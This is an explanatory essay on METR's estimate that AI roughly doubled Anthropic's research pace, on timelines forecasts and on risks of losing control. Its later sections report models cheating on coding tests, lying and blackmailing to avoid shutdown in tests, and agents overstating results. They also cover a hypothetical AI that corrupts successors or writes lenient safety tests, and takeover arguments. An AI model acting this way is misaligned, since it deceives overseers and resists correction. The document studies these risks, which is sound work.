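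In a March survey, the median answer from Anthropic's staff was that AI made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean AI was as useful as letting every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey in the company's February risk report, partly because of the small sample and how the questions were framed.

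### Tests of whether AI can do the research itself

AI does much worse when it has to supply the ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. Both already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence that they could invent one.

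The study of unpublished NeurIPS papers that Salvaggio cites is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis and colleagues (2026). *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that most benchmarks can't settle this question because they cover only narrow tasks with checkable results. Sending AI-written papers to a conference is not a much better test, since reviewers have too many papers to read and often disagree. Kirgis and colleagues instead had the original authors grade the agents' work on two papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute, but the original authors rejected both results.

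Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be harsh judges of someone else's work on their question. But METR's November tests support the same conclusion. Newsroom America reports that models failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These failures don't rule out a large speed-up. If people choose the ideas, AI can save them months of coding, debugging and monitoring experiments. Companies also have unreleased models that may do better. But the tests make it unlikely that the public models of mid-2026 could have replaced the researchers.

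### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment is the most thorough outside attempt to measure the overall effect at one company, Anthropic. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, a small METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, worked inside the company. The team interviewed staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team also saw Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was helping and its forecasts for a future model. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave METR free use of its models. METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

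The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate, which left out the newest of these, was about 1.7.

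The confidence interval doesn't cover every source of doubt. When METR varied its analysis of the scores, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look more sudden than it was. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make the comparison misleading.

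METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which AI does best. The pace could be quite different for work that requires judgment, where METR found in its own tests that models were much weaker.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

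If Anthropic had started increasing its training compute more quickly, its models would have improved faster without any help from AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR checked this against the company's records and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

That leaves faster progress in methods, which could have several causes. Anthropic might have hired more researchers, given them more chips for experiments or adopted a productive new technique. METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but considers this figure very uncertain. It also thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. Both could be true if progress first sped up for a mixture of reasons and AI has since become the main reason it stays fast.

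Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. According to Mowshowitz, the company also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would be useful to competitors. METR was free to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. The redacted evidence may not be decisive, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

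*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong that began in 2024, proposes a different cause, the training used for reasoning models. Developers train these models with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and coding agents were not yet good enough to explain that change. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but not until late 2025, perhaps because it was late to benefit from the same kind of training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support, since it found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

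This is the best alternative explanation, and the public data can't rule it out. It fits less well with METR's judgment, because METR had access to Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning and still gave AI most of the credit. But readers have to trust METR on this.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. With so few models on the graph, it is hard to tell a jump from a steeper line.

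Another way to test the claim is to estimate how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress. Cotra notes that progress comes from training compute as well as better methods. If the two normally contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labor and chips for experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of better methods takes nine times as much labor. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

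A tenfold speedup would be like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, which is surprisingly close to her figure. That report does not fit Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the spring. On Cotra's assumptions, a gain of 2.5 would make overall progress only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. Kwa counted only the help from coding agents, and Anthropic's internal models have improved since. But unless AI's help roughly quadrupled in a few months, either some of the acceleration has another cause or one of the two calculations is wrong.

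### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". In the version that took effect in July 2026, as Cotra summarizes it, there are two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to AI R&D.
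2. The doubling is plausibly due to AI automating AI R&D, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic's public statements moved closer to the threshold during 2026. In April it said that the speed-up from AI was well short of a doubling and came mostly in engineering, not research judgment. In August it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had become too easy to show further improvement, according to Benzinga (2026).

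The private version of the August report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

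In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argues that the company already has. METR found that progress had roughly doubled and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase, which seems to satisfy both conditions. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted material.

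Cotra's argument is reasonable but not conclusive. The threshold concerns overall capabilities, while METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold also depends on how strictly one reads the second condition. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8, which falls slightly short on a strict reading. The wording supports Cotra, though, because the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause, and it allows Anthropic to act on a doubling it expects but has not yet observed. A warning threshold would also be of little use if a company waited for certainty before admitting that it had crossed it. The uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to show whether the pace has just doubled or is about to.

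### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

A company whose models improve twice as fast as before may have moved to a new, steady pace. If the acceleration were self-sustaining, the pace would keep rising. On nostalgebraist's reading of the public scores, Anthropic's progress followed a roughly straight line before late 2025 and a steeper straight line afterward. There is no clear sign yet of an upward curve, though the data are sparse and a year may be too short for one to become visible.

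Anthropic's other inputs also changed. Kwa writes that compute is tripling every year, so research effort would keep increasing even if AI's contribution stopped growing. To find out whether the loop could sustain itself, researchers would need to estimate how much of the acceleration would remain if compute stopped growing. METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration doesn't measure this, because AI's help might have had much less effect without the additional chips.

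According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That makes a faster pace more likely, but it doesn't show that AI alone would be enough. Cotra acknowledges that if ideas keep getting harder to find, AI has to help researchers more and more just to keep progress at its new speed. She still thinks the gains could compound very quickly, and her simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

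The staff reports Cotra cites do not yet support such rapid compounding. Between March and the autumn, the productivity gain reported by Anthropic's employees rose from about four times to about twelve. AECI scores were rising by about 29 points a year, which would be roughly 17 points in those seven months. If one AECI point is worth about the same as one ECI point, researchers became about 7% more productive with each point. Cunningham and colleagues' earlier figures implied 9%, and they calculated that a self-sustaining loop needs about 15%. The March survey and the later informal reports may not be comparable, but the gain would have had to reach about 43 times by the autumn to average 15% per point.

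## When superintelligence is expected, and how good past forecasts were

In 1965 I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years away. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005.

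The AI Futures Project lists two other early forecasts. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has said since 2001 that AI has a 50% chance of reaching human level by 2028.

Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg all estimated how many operations the brain performs each second and when computers would match it. The AI Futures Project thinks their forecasts have held up well compared with what most of their contemporaries would have said. That assessment is fair for Kurzweil and Legg, whose dates could still prove right. But supercomputers passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed well before 2010, and nobody knew how to build a human-level mind with them.

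### How forecasters arrive at a date

Later forecasters tried to estimate the compute needed to train such a mind as well as to run it. Ajeya Cotra did this in 2020, allowing for better algorithms, and got a median of 2050 for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Davidson's 2023 model added AI's help with AI research and gave a date of 2040 for AGI. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with newer data the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

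Another method is to extrapolate revenue. In late 2025 the leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing roughly fourfold annually. If that growth continued, their revenue would reach $100 trillion a year, about the size of the world economy, by the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project gives this method some weight but notes that every earlier technology boom eventually leveled off.

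Experts have given less consistent answers. In a 2023 survey, AI academics' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that could do every job. Machines that are better at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many of the academics had not thought hard about the question.

### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

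The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a story by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later. Co-author Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, replaced the calculations behind the scenario with a new model. It has three stages:

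1. **Coding.** The model extends METR's time-horizon trend until AI could replace a company's entire coding staff. It bends the trend down for slower growth in chips and staff, and up for AI's own help with research.
2. **Research judgment.** AI gets better at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. This stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human at this and makes human AI researchers obsolete.
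3. **Takeoff.** AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. The speed depends mostly on whether its research judgment improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.

In some runs the last stage produces ASI within months. In others it fizzles out until more compute arrives.

The new model forecasts a slower takeoff than the model behind *AI 2027*. The old model assumed that each doubling of AI's boost to research would take about 70% as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only research judgment improves. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take about 19 months under the old assumption and 13 years under the new one. The forecasts differ by less than this because the new model also includes growth in compute and improvements in coding. Successive doublings still get shorter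 in 38% of its runs.

The new model also moved the median date for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would help with research before that date. The old model had left out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and it contained a bug. Another year came from including the compute that experiments need.

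Both forecasters then adjusted the results using their own judgment. Lifland's median for full automation of coding was mid-2032, with a 10% chance of it happening by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of it happening after 2085. He gave a 30% chance that ASI would follow within a year, and 60% within three years. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was late 2029.

### How the dates moved in 2026

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding forward to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. AI had improved at coding faster than they expected. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, which shows how much the date depends on a guess about what a given time horizon means.

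Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added a method that relies less on time horizons. They estimated how much AI speeds up a company's programmers, subtracted 1 (because a speedup of 1 means no help) and assumed that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled programmers' speed, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in spring 2028. With a doubling time of three and a half months, which Anthropic's staff surveys suggest, the date would be late 2027.

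Extrapolating revenue gave similar dates to extrapolating time horizons. The AI Futures Project found this somewhat encouraging, but admitted that its members might have unconsciously chosen estimates that confirmed their existing views.

METR's assessment of Anthropic led to a much larger revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculated that progress at Anthropic was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

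In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a speedup this large by November less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that matched METR's findings, and these gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. But selecting the few matching runs does not correct the model if it was wrong, and the team could not determine why it had missed. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These support a short timeline better, but several of them depend on the same METR report, and much of that report's evidence is secret.

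In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) simulates how much progress would follow once AI has fully automated AI research. The simulation replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. It holds compute fixed and assumes nobody pauses for safety checks.

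The results depend mainly on three inputs:

| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial increase in the speed of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times | About 10¹¹ times |

The simulation draws values from these ranges many times and calculates how quickly software improves in each case. As software approaches its limits, r falls to zero and progress stops.

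Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. A year of progress means what software and compute together have recently produced in a year. They assume that software has supplied half of this, so three years of overall progress would require six years of software progress. An initial eightfold speedup in software progress would be enough if the pace held steady for the year. Fitting ten years into one would require software to improve at an average of 20 times its recent pace, so in most cases the pace would have to keep rising.

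Critics often say such models make guesses look like measurements. For example, Davidson and Houlden put the chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump at about 60%, but this figure follows directly from the range they chose for r, which they spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If they had lowered both ends of that range by a quarter, to 0.3 and 2.7, the chance would have been 45%. The available data could not rule out this lower range.

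Forethought concedes much of this, warning of "garbage in, garbage out" and against trusting the exact numbers. It concludes more broadly that progress could easily be more than three times as fast over a year and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a completely new approach to AI. The model is most useful for showing which assumptions each outcome needs. Writing assumptions down also makes errors easier to find. The AI Futures Project, for example, discovered that its old model had ignored diminishing returns.

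### Cotra's extrapolation

In November 2026, Cotra gave a much simpler argument for superintelligence within a year, a forecast she calls the naive extrapolation. The argument starts from the doubled pace of progress at Anthropic and assumes that the gains compound.

Compounding makes a large difference. At a steady twice the old rate, a year brings two years of progress. If the pace were twice the old rate for four months, four times for the next four and eight times for the last four, the year would bring about 4.7 years of progress.

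Cotra estimates that researchers are working about ten times as fast, but she calls this very uncertain and says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. The statistician Olle Häggström, who thinks AI development should halt almost immediately, points out that her word "naively" acknowledges an oversimplification (Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*).

The extrapolation would fail if something other than AI caused much of the speedup. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli (2026) notes in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR did not rule out more compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli calculates that doubling the growth rate of Anthropic's compute for experiments would alone make overall progress 1.24 times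 as fast.

He also doubts that AI makes researchers anywhere near ten times as fast. Even a sevenfold gain would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to keep the latest models. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a gain of only about 1.3 times. That understates the total benefit of AI, because OpenAI asked them to compare the latest models with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, but it is still a good reason to distrust the figure of ten.

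Even if METR is right about the present, compounding could stop if ideas get harder to find faster than AI becomes more helpful.

### What AI researchers said in interviews

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on 40- to 60-minute interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

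Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected roughly the same path, in which AI first helps with coding, then handles parts of a research project, and finally runs whole projects alone. Their predictions diverged after that. They agreed that recursive self-improvement was possible but disagreed about when it might happen, and the academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the people at leading companies.

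Seventeen participants also expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Participants gave competition and the shortage of compute as reasons. One estimated that $100,000 of computing might do research work worth $1 million in salaries, which would make it wasteful to sell that capacity to customers. Others thought companies would have to release their best models to satisfy investors. If the seventeen are right, public models will become a worse guide to how close a takeoff is.

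The sample cannot show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven took part. They recruited both from papers and workshops on self-improving AI and through participants' recommendations, which probably favored people who already took the subject seriously. The interviews also took place before most of the events that shortened other people's timelines in 2026.

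### How recent forecasts have done

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, a year of change in the scenario would take about 18 months, and its takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In August 2026, with more data, the AI Futures Project raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

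The scenario's less measurable predictions had mixed results. It correctly predicted rapid coding automation in early 2026 and that China's best models would be about six months behind. But it also predicted that China's government would bring the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, which does not appear to have happened. The AI Futures Project thinks the leading American companies have worse security than the scenario described.

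Most other forecasters were further off. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
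| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solution of a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | 2026 |

The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd says someone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Todd may have been too optimistic about revenue, but he was right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

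Progress sped up in 2024, and he attributes many of his errors to often forecasting something halfway between the old trend and the new one, when the faster trend continued. This also limits what his comparison can show, because the boldest forecasts look best when progress stays fast, whether or not their reasoning was good, and would have looked worst if the trend had slowed.

Over longer periods, forecasts have been both too early and too late, so a long timeline is no safer a guess than a short one. Good and Moravec expected human-level machines too early, while the researchers who did not expect AI to solve a famous mathematical problem until about 2054 were wrong by nearly three decades.

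### Why a good record may not carry over

Accurate forecasts of test scores and revenue are weaker evidence about superintelligence than they seem. As with economic growth, people who expect an explosion and people who expect slower change often make similar predictions about the period before AI can do most research by itself. *AI 2027* describes fairly steady progress until early 2027 and then a sudden transformation. A reader of Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected in a comment that being right about the steady part does not show that the transformation will follow. Lifland replied to the blog's author that some evidence will distinguish the two views before AI can do most research, though people will have to look for it carefully.

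How much a correct forecast should change someone's mind depends on what the other side expected. Suppose you give superintelligence by 2030 a 20% chance. If believers and doubters had been equally confident that AI would master FrontierMath by 2026, AI's success is no reason to change that figure. If believers had thought it twice as likely as doubters did, you should raise the figure to about 33%.

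Revenue is an even less direct measure. *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Yet when Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario in February, AI's help with AI research, the quantity that matters most for takeoff, scored only 17%. Kokotajlo explained on Second Thoughts that the score was low mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. By November, after METR's report, the project put the same quantity five months ahead of the scenario, so estimates of it can change a lot within a year.

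Even a correct forecast of when AI will automate AI research would leave the date of superintelligence open. Tadepalli points out that many people with long timelines already accept that AI may soon do AI research well, but doubt that it would quickly master fields where data are scarce and success is hard to judge. METR's report has no evidence on whether it would. Patel (2026) disagrees with the doubters, arguing in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that automated research would bring so much progress in a single year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier in 2026 he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away.

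*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) also records a late November conversation between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gave about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, but both thought an explosion was already likely enough to need a plan.

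## Why a fast takeoff could escape human control

People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer correct it or stop it from doing harm. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) grades loss of control on a three-level scale. A deviation causes harm that people can easily contain. A bounded loss of control causes severe damage that is very hard to contain. A strict loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe damage possible.

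*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the danger as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control. The gap widens when AI's abilities grow faster than people's control, so AI that people could manage after a slow takeoff might be unmanageable after a fast one. Whether a widening gap leads to catastrophe depends heavily on what people let AI do and how well they can monitor it and intervene. But there are several reasons to expect an intelligence explosion to widen the gap.

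### Work that runs on human time

Ord points out that an intelligence explosion would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. A company can start using a new model immediately, but safety researchers may need months to understand how it behaves. The company's leaders also need time to decide whether to release it, and a parliament may take years to pass a law.

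Suppose a safety problem takes 12 months to solve, and the first model that needs the solution is one year of progress away at today's pace. If AI progress speeds up and safety research does not, the solution comes too late:

| Pace of AI progress | The model arrives after | The solution is late by | Progress during the 12 months, at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 12 months | 0 months | 1 year |
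| 3 times | 4 months | 8 months | 3 years |
| 10 times | About 5 weeks | Almost 11 months | 10 years |

The last row shows the tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues consider possible after full automation. At that pace, the newest models are nine years of progress beyond the one the researchers set out to make safe, so the solution may not work on them.

### Fewer chances to learn from mild failures

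Much of what developers know about alignment comes from failures in models too weak to do great harm. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, describes the first models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most such models would blackmail people in test scenarios to prevent a shutdown. Anthropic then found that fairly simple changes to its training data made a large difference, and from September 2025 its new models almost never behaved this way in those tests.

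Larger jumps between models would leave fewer weak models to learn from. If a company releases a model every three months, each release brings three months of progress at today's pace, but 30 months at ten times that pace. About 30 months separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 44 points higher on the ECI. If Anthropic had gone straight from one to the other, nobody outside the company would have seen the failures of 2025 before facing a far more capable model. The company could still have examined unfinished versions during training. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception, and Anthropic fixed most of the problem before release.

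### Checking work that people no longer do

Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of its R&D work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Chan and colleagues, who cite these figures, worry that people who leave AI research to AI will lose the opportunity and the expertise to find problems. People who only read an AI's summaries may not learn to recognize suspicious results the way they would by running hundreds of experiments themselves. AI could do some of the checking, but nobody yet knows how to rely on it for this, and recent models have become harder to oversee.

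A misaligned AI could also pass on its flaws. If it helps to train its successor, it could choose examples that teach its own preferences, or write a safety test that a flawed successor would pass. Ord warns that a single unaligned AI might deliberately corrupt every later one in this way. An AI could also do this unintentionally if it has learned to chase high scores and designs scoring rules that reward the same habit. Faster development makes such a flaw harder to remove, because more generations inherit it before it is found. If an audit takes six months to find the flaw, two generations will have inherited it if each takes three months to develop, compared with 26 if each takes a week.

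### The claim that the first attempt must succeed

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, go much further. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims that if anyone builds an ASI with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviews the argument, which depends on five main premises:

1. AI systems are "grown, not crafted". Training adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody can read a system's goals from them.
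2. Training an AI to succeed at difficult tasks makes it pursue goals, and these will differ from the ones its developers intended. Evolution favored people who survived and reproduced, but people ended up wanting ice cream.
3. An ASI with such goals would have little use for people and good reason to stop them from interfering.
4. It would win any conflict with humanity, because it would think much faster and could invent technologies that nobody could anticipate.
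5. Developers could not correct their mistakes by trial and error, because the first serious failure would kill them.

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, illustrates the fifth and most unusual premise by comparing the problem to choosing a colleague, Bob, as dictator of your country. You could first make him the mock dictator of a town, but he would know that the townspeople were watching and could still remove him. His good behavior there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Similarly, developers can safely test an AI only when it has no real opportunity to take over. They could trick a weaker AI into believing that it had one, but it would differ from an AI they couldn't fool.

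Engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of landing on Mars, where nobody can reproduce the real conditions beforehand. Some landers crash even though engineers understand the physics well. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI researchers understand their systems far less well than engineers understand Mars landings. Yudkowsky doesn't consider alignment impossible, though. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that none of the difficulties he listed would be beyond human science if people had a century and unlimited retries.

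### Whether an AI's goals would be dangerous

Yann LeCun rejects the second and third premises. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to dominate because they evolved through competition for status and survival, not because they are intelligent. An AI has no such history, they argued, so it could be far more intelligent than us without wanting power.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered that an AI doesn't need to want power for its own sake. A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. LeCun replied that engineers would have to be remarkably foolish to give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. Both men accept that a badly chosen goal could be dangerous. They disagree about whether developers can reliably give an AI the right goals and safeguards, which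 is the alignment problem.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that the book builds its conclusion into its definition of intelligence. The objection has some merit, since a system might answer questions brilliantly without pursuing any aim of its own. But companies are building agents that pursue goals, because customers will pay for them. Kraus makes the better criticism that AI development differs from evolution. Developers routinely pause the process, test the results and make changes, which no engineer could do with evolution.

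### Whether alignment improves with ability

Results from recent models partly support that criticism. Anthropic measures alignment partly with an AI auditor, which tries to provoke bad behavior while another AI judges the result. By this measure, Leike writes, models became much better aligned between May and November 2025, even as they became more capable. Some of the improvement could be pretense, because models sometimes recognize when they are being tested. But when Anthropic removed training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of tests, the model also behaved better, so Leike thinks pretense explains only a small part of the improvement.

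Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes how such results changed some researchers' minds. Models seem to learn a good deal about human values from the human writing they are trained on, which few people had expected. David Dalrymple, of a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough.

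Leike himself says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models do. Once models are too capable for people to follow their actions, developers will have to improve scores on tests that they can't inspect or fully trust. The progress of 2025 is good evidence that developers can align systems at or below human level, but much weaker evidence that they can align superintelligence, because the methods behind that progress depend on people understanding what the models do.

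### Whether warning signs would come first

The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares draw too sharp a line between safe and deadly AI. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), he argues that abilities grow continuously and that developers keep giving AI more responsibility. In the comparison with Bob, this would mean that Bob runs a real town, then a province, and only much later a country. If each new version were slightly more misaligned, people would see larger and larger failures long before one could kill everybody. Barak finds it very unlikely that AI would hide its intentions perfectly through all these stages while still failing at other tasks.

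One reader argued that even with gradual progress, an AI would at some point be able to take over for the first time, and no earlier test would have included that opportunity. Another pointed out that AI might learn to hide its intentions well before it was able to take over. Researchers could then study deception only in weaker AIs that were bad at it, and what they learned might not apply to more capable ones.

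These replies show that warnings might stop while the danger remains, but not that there would be no warnings. Kraus also finds it implausible that people would ignore them all. In the book's story of a takeover, an AI starts a plague that lasts for years, and nobody suspects AI of causing it. But how useful a warning is depends on how fast AI progresses. If a clear warning would come two years before the danger at today's pace, people would have about ten weeks to respond at ten times that pace.

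Even a misaligned superintelligence might fail to take control. Kraus suggests that better security and constant monitoring by other AI systems would make a takeover harder, and that billions of capable AI agents might resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to cooperate with one another and exclude people. Such cooperation is more likely if the agents have the same flaws, which could happen if they all descend from the same few models.

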